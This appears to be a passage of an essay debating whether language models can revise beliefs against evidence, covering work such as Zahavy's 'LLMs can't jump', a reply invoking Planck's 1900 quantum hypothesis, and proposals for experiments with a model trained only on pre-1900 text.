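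Recent mathematics provides stronger evidence for current models, which have refuted conjectures that most experts expected to be true. Mullainathan considers the disproof of the unit distance conjecture a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the literature. But a mathematical counterexample doesn't depend on an instrument that could be faulty, so these results do not show that models can tell whether a measurement or a theory is wrong. Larger models may be no better at this. In the experiments with implanted false facts, they retained those facts at least as firmly as smaller models did.

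Some researchers doubt that scaling up language models can ever be enough for them to use evidence that contradicts their corpus. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can generalise from examples and derive consequences from premises, but cannot invent new premises to explain a surprising fact. He thinks inventing such premises requires an ability to simulate the physical world, as Einstein did when he imagined a person falling.

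Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck needed no such simulation in 1900, when he proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. They argue that classical theory's prediction of infinite energy forced him to look for a new premise, and that a language model lacks any mechanism that penalizes an error enough to force a revision. As evidence, they cite a test in which the uncertainty of models' outputs barely changed while their accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This suggests the models could not tell when they were wrong, much like the self-reviews in Zhang's study, but it does not show that a physical penalty is what they were missing. The history is also doubtful, because Planck was responding largely to new infrared measurements that his earlier formula did not fit, and the infinite energy became a famous problem only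 later.

An experiment could settle much of this with a model that reasons as well as the best current ones but has read nothing written after 1900. There may be too little old text to train one. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Researchers could instead give current models unpublished experimental results that contradict an accepted claim, record which assumption each model gives up, and wait for further experiments to show which assumption was false.
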